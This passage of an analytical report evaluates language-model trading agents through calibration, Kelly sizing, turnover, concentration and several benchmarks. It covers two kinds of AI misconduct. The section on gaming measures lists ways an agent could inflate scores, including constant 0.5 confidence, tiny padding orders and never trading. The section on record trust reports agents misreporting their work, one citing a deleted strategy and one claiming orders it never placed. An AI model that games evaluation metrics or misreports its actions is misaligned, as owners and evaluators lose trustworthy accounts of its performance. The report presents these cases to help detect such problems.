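| GLM-5.1 | 0.322 | 0.82 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.352 | 0.85 | 8 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 0.357 | 0.86 | 6 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.367 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.387 | 0.89 | 7 |
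| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 0.425 | 0.93 | 3 |

This pattern could explain the whole column, and the little published evidence fits that inference. Explaining Step-3.5-Flash's figure this way would require a constant confidence of 0.86, and the two published orders from its trading have confidences of 0.85 and 0.82.

Hit rates near one half are also plausible. If a typical stock has a volatility of 35% a year, the average returns in the attribution table imply that the chance of a held stock rising the next day was between 49% for Kimi and 52% for Qwen (own calculation). A three-point difference in hit rate can't explain an 18-point spread in ECE, so most of the spread probably comes from how high a confidence each model tends to state.

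The unpublished Brier scores would help test this. A model with constant confidence and a 50% hit rate has a Brier score of 0.25 plus the square of its ECE, which is 0.31 for Claude and 0.43 for Doubao. A clearly lower score would mean the model's confidence distinguished better orders from worse ones (own calculation).

Expected calibration error (ECE) has almost no relation to trading results, with a rank correlation of 0.04 with return and 0.01 with selection alpha (own calculation). Doubao had the worst ECE of the ten models but also the highest Sharpe ratio and the lowest turnover. Its overconfidence didn't directly lower its returns, because the harness doesn't use stated confidence to size positions.

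### Alpha Arena

Confidence affected position sizes in Alpha Arena, a real-money trading contest that the company Nof1 ran in October and early November 2025. Six models each received $10,000 to trade futures on six cryptocurrencies, and they could borrow to trade more. Every two to three minutes, each model received prices and technical indicators. Each order had to include a confidence from 0 to 1, a profit target and a stop-loss (a price at which the position closes at a loss).

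According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, trading fees dominated the results of early trials. The company responded with a prompt that encouraged fewer, larger positions and tied their size to the model's stated confidence.

Qwen3-Max routinely stated the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest. Nof1 found this ordering in every run and wrote that it "appears decoupled from actual trading performance". Qwen3-Max also routinely took the largest positions, often several times those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

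The final results of Nof1's contest could suggest that more confident models traded better. GPT-5 lost 63% of its money, as Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports, and Gemini, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also lost money. Only Qwen and DeepSeek v3.1 avoided a loss. The most confident model was one of these two, and the least confident came last. But if confidence and results were unrelated, this would still happen about once in 15 contests (own calculation), and the contest lasted little more than two weeks. Nof1 published no hit rates, so nobody can calculate an ECE from its report.

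In one trade that Nof1 published in full, Claude bought about $67,000 of bitcoin with an account of $10,259 and stated a confidence of 0.72. It bought at $108,026, with a target of $111,000 and a stop at $106,361. An evaluator could score whether bitcoin reaches the target before the stop. If the price moves at random with no trend, the probability of this is the distance from the purchase price to the stop divided by the distance between the stop and the target, which is 1,665/4,639, or 36%. If the 0.72 referred to this event, Claude was claiming twice the probability expected by chance.

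Claude held the position through 443 more decisions. At the last one, bitcoin stood at $110,857.50, and the chance of reaching the target first had risen to 97% even if the price moved randomly (own calculations). Claude still reported a confidence of 0.72, apparently copying its original figure, which the harness included in the account data at each step. The trade made money, but Claude's stated confidence was not an up-to-date probability of reaching the target.

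### Why calibration matters for position size

The Kelly rule is a standard formula for the share of an account to stake on a bet. It maximizes the long-run growth rate of the account. For an even-money bet, which wins or loses the amount staked, the rule is:

stake = 2 × probability of winning − 1

An agent with a confidence of 0.85 would stake 70% of its account, and one with a confidence of 0.55 would stake 10%. The growth per bet, measured in the logarithm of wealth, depends on the true probability *p*:

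growth = *p* × ln(1 + stake) + (1 − *p*) × ln(1 − stake)

Suppose the true probability is 0.55 in every row of this table (own calculations).

| Stated confidence | Stake | Growth per bet | Typical account after ten bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 10% | +0.005 | 105% of the start |
| 0.60 | 20% | About 0 | 100% |
| 0.85 | 70% | −0.25 | 8% |

All three agents have the same real edge. An agent that overstates the probability by five points gains nothing from that edge, and one that overstates it by 30 points nearly empties a typical account. Cautious bettors often stake half of what the rule recommends, but at a confidence of 0.85 half is still 35% of the account, and the account shrinks by about 3% per bet.

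The average outcome does not show this danger. Staking 70% of the account on each bet, with a true probability of winning of 0.55, gives an expected profit of 7% of the account per bet. But that average comes from a few accounts that win nearly every time and grow very large, while most accounts shrink towards zero.

Trading agents don't necessarily follow the Kelly rule. Claude's bitcoin trade stood to gain about $1.79 for every dollar it could lose. At Claude's stated probability of 72%, the Kelly stake would be 56% of the account. Claude risked about 10%, which is the Kelly stake for a probability of 42% (own calculations). Its position was therefore much more cautious than its stated confidence implied, and an owner who automated sizing from that confidence would remove this caution.

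### Questions with a defined outcome

Part of the error in KTD-Fin may arise because its prompt never defines what the confidence refers to. KalshiBench largely avoids this problem by taking its questions from Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market whose contracts specify exactly what counts as a yes. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* tested five models on 300 such questions. The questions were all resolved in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended, and 40% of the answers were yes. The models had to answer yes or no and then give the probability of yes from 0 to 100, and the prompt included an instruction to be calibrated.

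A forecaster who always gave the base rate of 40% would have a Brier score of 0.24. The last column is this report's own calculation.

| Model | Answers right | Average confidence | ECE | Brier score | Brier score if rescored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 0.120 | 0.227 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 0.284 | 0.339 | 0.22 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 0.298 | 0.347 | 0.24 |
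| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 0.297 | 0.346 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 65.3% | 80.1% | 0.395 | 0.433 | 0.25 |

Only Claude's published score beat the base rate. GPT-5.2, which ran with extended reasoning and produced 26 times as much output as Claude, had the worst calibration. The paper concludes that extra reasoning increases models' confidence more than their accuracy.

The published tables cast doubt on both findings. The prompt asked for the probability of yes, and GPT-5.2's recorded number was above 50% on 299 of the 300 questions. If the model had followed the prompt, it should have answered yes almost every time and been right about 40% of the time. It was right 65% of the time, so it must often have answered no while giving a high number. It probably wrote "95" to mean that it was 95% sure of its own answer, and the scoring counted that as a 95% chance of yes.

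The last column rescores the answers by treating each number's distance from 50% as the model's confidence in its own yes or no. The rescoring is approximate because it uses only the published averages. Claude's score hardly changes, DeepSeek improves to match Claude, Kimi roughly matches the base rate, and GPT-5.2 comes close.

All five models remain overconfident after this correction, with average confidence exceeding accuracy by 4.5 points for Claude at the low end and 16 points for Qwen at the high end. The three models that the paper describes as using extended or enhanced reasoning have the three largest gaps, so the finding about reasoning may be partly right. But the models come from different companies, and a fair test would run the same model with and without the extra reasoning.

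KalshiBench therefore also had a problem with what confidence meant, even though its contracts defined the outcomes. Evaluators can catch this error by checking that a model's probability is above 50% when it answers yes and below 50% when it answers no.

### Forecasting in 2026

The KalshiBench models are about a year old, and AI forecasters have improved a lot since. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the margin was 20 points. The scores depend on the stated probabilities, so a badly overconfident team would have been very unlikely to match the professionals.

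Most bots are weaker than the ten best bots. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, as Wilson also found. On ForecastBench, another forecasting test, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concludes that leading models likely match the best human forecasters.

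To trade profitably, a trader has to beat the market price, so good forecasts alone are not enough. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum post, compared ForecastBench's forecasters with the market prices they were given. By 11 August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than the price, and none beat it after a correction for the number of forecasters tested.

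A forecaster that repeats the price of a well-calibrated market is also well calibrated, but it can't expect any profit and loses money to fees. An agent that forecast stocks this well would usually put a stock's chance of beating the index close to 0.5, and would rarely find a trade worth its cost. The high confidences in KTD-Fin are therefore a warning sign, even if current models can give sensible probabilities on other questions.

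### Feedback from a risk check

One way to improve an agent is to tell it how its earlier decisions turned out. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026) tested a version of this in the TradeArena simulator. Five models made 52 weekly decisions about the S&P 500, bitcoin and ether. Before each trade, a risk check reduced or blocked positions that broke its limits.

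The models ran under three conditions. With true feedback, the prompt described what the risk check had done to their recent orders. With placebo feedback, the prompt had the same fields but invented values. In the hidden condition, the prompt contained no feedback. The placebo matters because any text about risk might make a model more cautious.

Xue uses "calibration" to mean how closely the positions a model wants match those the risk check allows, not how closely confidence matches hit rates. The gap in the table is the total change the risk check made to the weights, averaged over the last quarter of the run, so a smaller gap is better.

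| Model | Gap, true | Gap, placebo | Gap, hidden | Return, true | Return, placebo | Return, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.52 | −23.2% | −30.6% | −31.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.53 | −30.8% | −20.9% | −24.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −12.5% | −27.4% | −30.6% |
| GLM-5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.59 | −30.6% | −30.5% | −29.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.62 | −16.9% | −27.4% | −26.6% |

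The gap was clearly smaller with true feedback than with the placebo for GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude. It was almost the same for GLM-5 and slightly larger for Kimi. Gemini adapted best to the limits but earned less with true feedback than in either of the other conditions.

Xue also notes that all five models came closer to the limits during their runs with true feedback. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with the placebo, because the models' intended exposure fell over time in all 15 runs, including those without true feedback.

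The returns are too noisy to show whether feedback helps. With true feedback, Gemini returned −30.8% in the main results but −19.9% in a second experiment in the same paper, under what seems to be the same condition. This gap of about 11 percentage points is larger than the gap between Gemini's true-feedback and placebo runs.

In that second experiment, three models received false reports of severe risk problems. All three reduced their target positions, although their own account data did not support the reports. GPT-5.5 and Claude earned 8.5 and 8.9 points less than with true reports, while Gemini earned 1.6 points more. Feedback based on faulty records can therefore do harm. It should come from exchange and broker records, which Ren and colleagues rank as the strongest kind of evidence about an agent. They rank the agent's own reasoning and confidence as the weakest.

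TradeArena leaves open whether feedback can improve confidence in the usual sense. To test this directly, an evaluator could tell one group of agents how often their past orders at each confidence level had turned out right, and give a placebo group invented hit rates. The evaluator would then compare the two groups' Brier scores on later orders.

### Training on final outcomes

Another approach is to change the model itself. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to estimate at each step of a task how likely it was to succeed. The main test used ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent carries out household tasks. The model attempted each task several times, and training rewarded it for solving the task and for stating a confidence close to the final outcome, which was scored as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Most versions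 of the reward were based on the Brier score.

The next table compares the untrained model with the four trained versions. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen step from a successful attempt has higher confidence than one from a failed attempt. It is 0.5 for random confidences and 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.42 | 0.05 to 0.12 |
| Brier score | 0.250 | 0.044 to 0.054 |
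| Average confidence | 0.48 | 0.08 to 0.16 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| Success rate of the 10% most confident early steps | 49% | 56% to 66% |

Hathidara warns that much of the large improvement in ECE comes from learning the base rate. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts last longer. A forecaster that always gave 5.7% would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.054, so by Brier score the worst trained version was no better than this constant forecast and the best was about 18% better (own calculation).

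The smaller gains in the last two rows are better evidence that the confidence became more informative. A control version trained without a calibration reward showed no such gain. The model learned to recognize sooner which tasks it would fail, but got no better at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. In a second text game, TextWorld, it did improve somewhat at this during the first few steps. Training did not reduce the share of tasks solved in either game.

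This result may not carry over to trading. A model can learn which household tasks are harder, but the next day's stock returns are mostly noise. If an agent has no real forecasting ability, the same training would teach it to state a confidence of about 0.5 on every order. That would still stop the owner from staking 70% of an account on a trade with even odds, but it would not help the agent choose better trades.

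A model trained on trading outcomes also has fewer independent examples to learn from. In a game, the model can attempt the same task many times with different results. Repeated runs over one stretch of market history all use the same price movements, so the model could learn which stocks rose in that period instead of when to be confident.

### Is ranking more important than calibration?

For an evaluator who wants to know whether an agent has any insight, calibration matters less than ranking, meaning whether the agent is more confident in predictions that are more likely to be right. An account's owner can correct poor calibration later, but can't add a ranking that the agent's confidence lacks.

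In KalshiBench, DeepSeek was more overconfident than Claude, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well. DeepSeek got 36% of all its answers wrong, compared with 15% of those it gave with more than 90% confidence. For Claude, the error rate fell from 31% to 21%. Kimi's and Qwen's most confident answers were hardly more reliable than their answers overall. Kimi's error rate was 31% on its most confident answers and 33% overall, and Qwen's was 32% and 34%. The figures for Claude and DeepSeek are based on only a few dozen highly confident answers each.

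Ranking orders by confidence is enough when an owner places a fixed number of equally large orders each day. It isn't enough for deciding how much to stake, or whether the day's best order is worth its cost, because on a bad day even that order may fall below the break-even hit rate. The agents with confidences of 0.55 and 0.85 in the Kelly example could rank a set of orders identically and still end up with very different account balances. FinAbstain's plan to shrink positions as uncertainty rises also depends on the size of the uncertainty score, not just its rank.

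Confidence scores that rank orders well overall can still rank the most confident ones poorly. Hathidara found that within the most confident 10% of steps, higher confidence did not reliably mean more success, and recommends relying on a broad band of high confidence rather than the very highest values. Kelly-style sizing instead puts the most money on the orders with the highest confidence.

Developers may be able to train a model for both ranking and calibration. In an experiment with recorded online shopping tasks, Hathidara compared a reward for ranking with rewards for calibration, including one based on the Brier score. AUROC was 0.85 with the ranking reward and 0.86 with the Brier reward, a difference well within the margin of error, and 0.56 after training with neither. The Brier reward is then the better default, because it also trains the model to state the right level of confidence.

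Evidence on whether stated confidence ranks trades correctly is as limited as evidence on its calibration. KTD-Fin and Alpha Arena publish no hit rates by confidence level, and the headline forecasts by Singh and Rezaeimanesh contained very little information for ranking trades. KTD-Fin's order logs should already contain the data for a first test. For each model, an evaluator could take the most and least confident purchases made on the same day and compare their returns, relative to the index, over the next five days. Comparing purchases within a day removes the market's overall movement, and the test works even if a model's confidence numbers are only signal strengths on its own scale.

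## Reading the measures together

In the main KTD-Fin test, GPT-5.5 returned 61.3% and Doubao-Seed-2.0 returned 61.0%, and both had a turnover of about 14 and an information ratio of 0.29. But GPT-5.5's account fell as much as 24.6% below its peak, while Doubao's never fell more than 15.6%. An owner choosing between them would need to compare several measures.

### Profiles of four agents

The table combines figures from Zhu and colleagues with two of this report's own calculations. One is volatility, which follows from the return and the Sharpe ratio. The other is the number of positions an agent replaces on an average day:

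positions replaced per day ≈ two-way turnover / 504 × effective positions

If the agent holds equal positions and no cash, turnover divided by 504 is the share of the portfolio it replaces in a day.

| | Qwen3.6-Plus | GPT-5.5 | Doubao-Seed-2.0 | Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 85.3% | 61.3% | 61.0% | −24.2% |
| Maximum drawdown | −24.5% | −24.6% | −15.6% | −45.5% |
| Volatility | 29% | 26% | 21% | 27% |
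| Selection alpha (points) | −0.7 | −14.9 | −4.7 | −77.8 |
| Two-way turnover | 31.9 | 14.4 | 14.2 | 85.3 |
| Effective positions | 200 | 27 | 250 | 11 |
| Positions replaced per day | 13 | 0.8 | 7 | 2 |
| ECE | 0.367 | 0.272 | 0.425 | 0.306 |

Qwen3.6-Plus held a very broad portfolio and steadily rotated its holdings, so no single company could affect its return much. Its return came from the market and from styles, so the fairest comparison would be a fixed rule with the same style exposures. Its average position was worth about 5,000 yuan at the start, small enough that the 5-yuan minimum would double the fee on a purchase.

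GPT-5.5 and Doubao traded the same amount of money, but GPT-5.5 made fewer, larger trades. It replaced about 420 positions over the whole test, while Doubao replaced about 3,900. GPT-5.5's result therefore depends on about a ninth as many choices, so luck could account for more of it. Doubao has the smallest drawdown of the four but the worst calibration, which would be dangerous on a platform that sizes positions by stated confidence.

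Kimi-K2.6's volatility is unremarkable and its ECE is better than Qwen's or Doubao's, but its turnover, concentration and alpha together show that it replaced about two of its eleven stocks every day and that the replacements did badly. Before fees, its average stock lost 0.64% relative to its styles between purchase and sale. GPT-5.5's average loss per stock was 0.75%, but Kimi traded six times as much money. GPT-5.5's figure has a standard error of more than half a percentage point, so its picks may have been better than this suggests (own calculations).

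### What ten models in one market can support

Among the ten models, returns were lower where turnover and concentration were higher, and had no visible relation to ECE. The correlations and their approximate intervals were calculated for this report.

| Measure | Rank correlation with total return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | −0.73 | −0.94 to −0.17 |
| HHI | −0.60 | −0.90 to 0.07 |
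| ECE | 0.04 | −0.62 to 0.67 |

Only the interval for turnover excludes zero, and that result is weaker than it looks. The correlation shrinks to −0.43 with the estimated returns before fees. Most of the correlation also comes from the gap between the four models with a turnover above 70 and the six below 45. Among those six, it is only −0.14. Among the 18 machine-learning baselines, which traded the same stocks at the same fees, it is 0.02 (own calculations).

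Turnover and HHI also overlap as warnings. Their correlation is 0.64, and controlling for turnover weakens the correlation between HHI and return to −0.25 (own calculation).

The ten models also shared one market, and if buying recent winners happened to do badly there, all the fast traders would have suffered at once. The data support only the claim that, in this period, the language models that traded most did worst, partly because of fees. They don't show that an owner could raise an agent's return by making it trade less, or that the same order would hold in a falling market. Detecting a true correlation of 0.4 with 80% probability would take about 50 models (own calculation), preferably in several markets.

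### Does a profile belong to the model?

All ten models in KTD-Fin had the same prompt and tools, so the sevenfold range in turnover comes mainly from the models. But a model's profile also depends on the setup. Hiding names and dates more than tripled Claude Opus 4.7's turnover in the short windows, and one sentence about cash in Wang's prompt cut the share of GPT-5.6 Luna's portfolio held in stocks by 30 percentage points.

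In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran four frameworks on five models during August and September 2025. A framework is the roles, prompts and memory built around a model. Every day, each agent in their benchmark, Agent Market Arena, chose to buy, sell or hold Tesla, BioMarin, bitcoin and ether. Qian and colleagues conclude that the framework mattered more than the model.

One odd piece of the evidence for this is that the HedgeFundAgent framework had identical results with all five models on each of the four assets, to the second decimal of return, volatility and drawdown. Qian and colleagues attribute the match to the framework's structure, in which sixteen specialist agents report to two managers. But five models are unlikely to agree on every decision for two months, so the decisions may have come from a fixed rule or a software fault instead of the models.

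Without HedgeFundAgent the picture is mixed. The table shows the gap between the best and worst average return, in percentage points (own calculation).

| Asset | Between frameworks | Between models |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 31.6 | 17.7 |
| Ether | 12.0 | 6.5 |
| BioMarin | 9.4 | 10.8 |
| Bitcoin | 5.4 | 10.0 |

Each model's average covers only three results and each framework's covers five, so chance inflates the gaps between models more. Particular combinations of model and framework also mattered a lot. On Tesla, TradeAgent lost 38.7% with GPT-4.1 and gained 21.9% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Two months of results on four assets are too few to show whether the model or the framework has the larger effect in general, but they are enough to show that a result for "GPT-4.1" means little without the name of the framework.

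### The production record

Barton and colleagues have the largest record of how owners' settings affect an agent. In both of their fleets, owners could set five sliders, each from 1 to 5, for trading frequency, risk, trade size, holding style and diversification. They could also describe a strategy in their own words.

In DX Terminal Pro, every agent ran the same Qwen3-235B model and traded the same twelve memecoins. The median account ended with about half its starting value, and 16.2% of accounts made a profit. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within one hour, and the accounts' holdings became more alike as the contest went on. HHI doesn't capture this kind of concentration because it is calculated separately for each account.

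From June to August 2026, the later DXAP fleet of between 500 and 599 agents traded perpetual futures, which have no expiry date and allow leverage. Each extra level on the risk slider raised an agent's leverage by 0.425 on average, so going from the lowest level to the highest added about 1.7. When owners named a leverage in their strategy text, the agent's actual leverage followed it closely, with a rank correlation of 0.84.

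The agents did not account for how risky each asset was. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal bands by the asset's volatility over the previous 24 hours. At a leverage of 5, a 20% price move against a position wipes out all the money put into it. The last column shows how many typical daily moves that 20% equals (own calculation).

| Volatility band | Hourly volatility | Median leverage | Median position | Liquidated | Median return | Daily moves to total loss |
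|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmest | 0.31% | 5.0 | $3,500 | 0.7% | −0.11% | 13.3 |
| Second | 0.49% | 5.0 | $4,000 | 2.2% | −0.34% | 8.3 |
| Third | 0.70% | 5.0 | $5,000 | 4.6% | −0.45% | 5.8 |
| Fourth | 0.94% | 5.0 | $5,140 | 3.9% | −0.49% | 4.3 |
| Fifth | 1.22% | 5.0 | $5,405 | 3.6% | −0.55% | 3.4 |
| Wildest | 1.75% | 5.0 | $5,000 | 4.3% | −0.98% | 2.3 |

Positions were larger in the more volatile assets. To keep risk equal across volatility bands, an agent would have had to cut its leverage from 5 in the calmest band to about 0.9 in the most volatile (own calculation).

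A liquidation is the forced closing of a position whose losses have used up nearly all the money behind it. The fleet had 205 liquidations, which made up 74% of its gross losses. Of these, 128 came from one configuration: agents with a momentum strategy and the frequency slider at its maximum. That configuration held about 11% of all positions, and roughly 18% of them ended in liquidation, compared with 1.4% of positions elsewhere (own calculation). Momentum agents with a lower frequency setting had no liquidations in 411 positions. Owners chose these settings, so part of the difference may come from what else they asked for. A risk report by configuration would still have shown the problem at once.

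Asking the model to consider the risk of liquidation didn't help. Agents stated their distance to liquidation on 45% of entries but chose the same position sizes anyway, and 5.8% of those positions ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2% of the others. Automatically closing every position at a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have worked better. It would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points per position, mostly by preventing very large losses, but no exit rule made the fleet profitable.

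Whether a setting or the strategy text prevails also depends on the platform. In DX Terminal Pro, the sliders limited what the strategy text could do. In DXAP, text that called for frequent trading overrode a low setting for trading frequency. What agents saw on screen also affected their choices. DXAP agents saw the top three gainers on a leaderboard, and they picked assets just inside that cutoff 1.75 times as often as assets just outside it.

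Barton and colleagues conclude that the machinery around the model determines behaviour more than the model does. Their data are stronger evidence that the machinery affects behaviour than that it matters more than the model. On 22 July, 86 of 91 active DXAP agents ran the same model, qwen3.7-plus, and with almost no variation in models, the data can't show how much the model matters. KTD-Fin has the opposite limitation, because it varied the model and kept the settings fixed.

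In a separate replay of 416 recorded situations, three leading models fell short of the best achievable result by nearly identical amounts, between 2.63% and 2.64%, and no difference was statistically significant. Repeatability differed much more. When the models had to pick a trade and saw the same situation three times, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of cases and the two qwen3.7 models in 90% to 95%. Since all of their choices ranked close to chance, the similar results may reflect the difficulty of the task more than equal skill. That difficulty may also explain the changed choices, because a model that can't distinguish between a hundred assets has little basis for choosing the same one twice.

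Most DXAP accounts ran on a simulator that charged no slippage (the loss from trading at a worse price than the quoted one) and liquidated positions about twice as late as the real exchange would, so real accounts would have done worse.

### How agents can game each measure

There is an easy way to score well on each measure in the KTD-Fin panel. None of the studies found an agent doing this on purpose, but a developer who tunes an agent to a published score could end up with the same behaviour.

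| Trick | Score that improves | Pair that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| State 0.5 on every order | ECE | ECE and resolution |
| Add many tiny orders at 0.5 | ECE | ECE by number of orders and by value |
| Buy the index and hold it | Turnover, HHI, alpha | Turnover and active share |
| Add many tiny positions | Number of stocks held | Number of stocks and HHI |
| Keep most of the account in cash | HHI, drawdown | HHI and invested share |
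| Never trade | Turnover, drawdown, fees | Abstention rate and invested share |
| Place one tiny order a day | Abstention rate | Abstention rate and turnover |

Tiny orders can hide overconfidence because the ECE counts every order equally. Suppose an agent places ten orders of 100,000 yuan with a confidence of 0.9 and is right on half of them. Its ECE is 0.40. It then adds 190 orders of 1,000 yuan with a confidence of 0.5 and is right on half of those. The ECE falls to 0.02, although the large orders are as overconfident as before. Weighting each order by its value gives an ECE of 0.34. At KTD-Fin's minimum fee, the extra orders cost only 950 yuan (own calculation).

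Tiny positions similarly inflate a simple count of holdings. An account with half its money in one stock and 0.2% in each of 250 others holds 251 stocks, but its HHI of 0.251 is the same as that of about four equally weighted stocks.

An agent that bought the CSI 300 on the first day and never traded again would have beaten five of the ten models by return. Its turnover would be about 0.5. Its selection alpha would be close to zero, and only Claude Opus 4.7 had a higher one. This would be a good portfolio for many customers, but selling it as stock picking would be deceptive. An active share close to zero would show that it closely matches the index.

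Agent Market Arena accidentally shows how well inactivity can score. DeepFundAgent with Gemini 2.0 Flash has a return and a volatility of exactly zero on bitcoin, and the results table marks that volatility as the best in its column. The scoring formula also gives a "hold" a return of zero, even though Qian and colleagues define it as keeping the current position. An agent that already owned bitcoin and chose to keep it would therefore get the same score as one that owned none.

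### Other ways to diagnose an agent

Three benchmarks from 2026 look for the step at which an agent's process goes wrong. Qu and Chen (2026), in *CLQT*, score agents on five questions:

- Do the trades follow from the agent's own analysis?
- Do they respond to useful signals more than to noise?
- Does turnover stay steady when markets become volatile?
- Does the agent respect its limits before the software enforces them?
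- Does it finish its tasks in a valid format?

In a year-long backtest on US stocks, five models each ran in two set-ups, as a committee with fixed roles and as a single autonomous agent. Qwen3-235B had the highest Sharpe ratio, 9.82, as a committee, but completed only 5 of its 26 rounds in that set-up. Reliability also depended on the set-up, with DeepSeek v3.1 scoring 0.99 out of 1 as a committee and 0.62 as a single agent.

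CLQT also shows that software faults can easily be mistaken for caution. In a live test of 18 trading days, two of six models often made no trades when they ran as single agents, Gemini 3.5 Flash on 9 days and MiniMax-M3 on 8. Gemini had used up its tool calls before submitting a decision, and MiniMax had produced output in an invalid format. A leaderboard would have recorded all 17 failures as abstentions. After Qu and Chen repaired the harness, neither model missed a day in the remaining six.

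The main finding is that agents' portfolios often don't match their analysis. Trades matched the direction of the signals 58% of the time, but when a separate language model judged whether the portfolio followed from the stated reasons, the average score was only 0.28 out of 1. The two numbers don't measure the same thing, since random trades would match the signals about half the time. The judge also saw the portfolio after the optimization software had changed the weights, so some of the mismatch comes from the software rather than the trading model.

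*Can Agentic Trading Systems Pay for Their Own Intelligence?* (Duan, Li and colleagues, July 2026) introduced TradeLens, a tool that includes the cost of running the model, which trading benchmarks usually leave out. It uses trading records and software logs to trace profit and cost to particular kinds of decision. Duan and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2's losses came mainly from its choice of assets and GLM-4.7's from its timing.

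Model costs can easily outweigh trading fees in a small account. The replay by Barton and colleagues cost $8.25 with qwen3.7-plus and $203.61 with Claude Fable 5. At those prices, an agent making hourly decisions would cost about $170 a year with qwen3.7-plus, or 1.7% of a $10,000 account, and about $4,300 with Claude Fable 5, or 43% (own calculation).

*FIDES-Live* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents keep to limits they set themselves. When making a decision, an agent can state a minimum cash share or a maximum position size, and the evaluator later checks the account against that limit. The test does not check whether the agent's prose fits its orders. Ten models kept to 94.4% of their stated limits over eight days of simulated cryptocurrency trading.

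That figure depends heavily on inactivity, because 97% of valid decisions contained no orders. Agents kept 97.6% of their limits when they proposed no orders, but only 62.6% when they did. Most of the drop occurred because the platform's risk check blocked some of the proposed orders, so the account could not reach the promised state. Where the check let the orders through, agents kept 139 of 150 limits, or 93% (own calculation). The number of limits also matters. GLM-5.3 has a perfect score from four limits, while GPT-5.4 kept 99.8% of 1,007.

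### How far to trust each kind of record

The measures draw on records that vary widely in quality. Ren and colleagues rank evidence about an agent from weakest to strongest, much as an auditor would. The last column applies their ranking to the measures in this report.

| Level | Evidence | What it supports here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | The agent's own reasoning and confidence | Stated reasons for trades or for abstaining |
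| 2 | Internal logs of orders, tool calls and memory | Turnover, HHI, cash share, abstention rate |
| 3 | Repeating the decision or stress-testing the agent | Repeatability, effect of hiding names |
| 4 | Inspection of the model's internal workings | None of the measures |
| 5 (strongest) | Records from a broker, an exchange or a blockchain | Actual holdings, fees and returns |

The agent's own account comes last because it can be wrong. One DXAP agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had deleted, and was still citing it three weeks later. In FIDES-Live, DeepSeek V3.2 reported two completed orders after a round in which it had placed none. Only 14% of its reports passed every check, although Tian and colleagues also count badly formatted reports as failures.

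Calibration is still worth measuring, because it tests the agent's stated confidence against market prices, which the agent can't change. Turnover and HHI could reach the strongest level if evaluators calculated them from a broker's statements. Backtests have no broker, so the best substitute is a complete log that other people can rerun.

### A minimum reporting set

Published studies fall far short of this standard. The 30 studies that Yao and Zheng audited describe the design of their agents far more clearly than their turnover and costs. Ren and colleagues looked for five things a reviewer needs to reconstruct a decision: the inputs with their times, the reasoning, the link from each order to its purpose, the exact model and settings, and any human intervention. No study recorded more than three. The field is also large enough to need a common format. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey,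 counts 80 studies of systems that trade and then react to the results.

This report proposes the following minimum.

| Publish | Details that matter |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Model version, full prompt, tools, position limits, owner settings, retry rules |
| Information | Test dates, training cutoff, whether the model saw real names and dates |
| Execution and costs | When orders fill, fees, slippage, cost of running the model |
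| Returns | Before and after costs, drawdown, alpha with an interval based on whole days |
| Comparisons | The index, an equal-weight portfolio and a simple rule on the same stocks |
| Repeat runs | The result of every run, including two with identical settings |
| Turnover | Two-way or one-way, without price drift, with the number and typical size of orders |
| Concentration | HHI and whether its weights include cash, largest position on any day, leverage |
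| Cash | Average share and its course over time |
| Inactivity | Chosen abstentions, format failures and rejected orders, counted separately |
| Confidence | The event and horizon it refers to, orders and hit rate at each level, Brier score |

Identical runs belong in the set because they show how large a difference chance can produce. Barton and colleagues gave two groups of agents the same prompt template, and the groups' results differed by about $3,500. In another comparison, starting the same agent 15 minutes later turned a loss of $88 into a gain of $21. If the results of two prompts or two models differ by less than those of identical runs, the difference may be due to chance.

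If a study can add only one thing, it should be a daily file with every weight, the cash balance, and each order with its confidence and outcome. Readers could then calculate turnover, HHI, cash share and calibration themselves and settle the questions of definition that the KTD-Fin paper leaves open. The file would be small, because even if a KTD-Fin agent held all 300 stocks on all 548 days, its holdings would fill only 164,400 rows.
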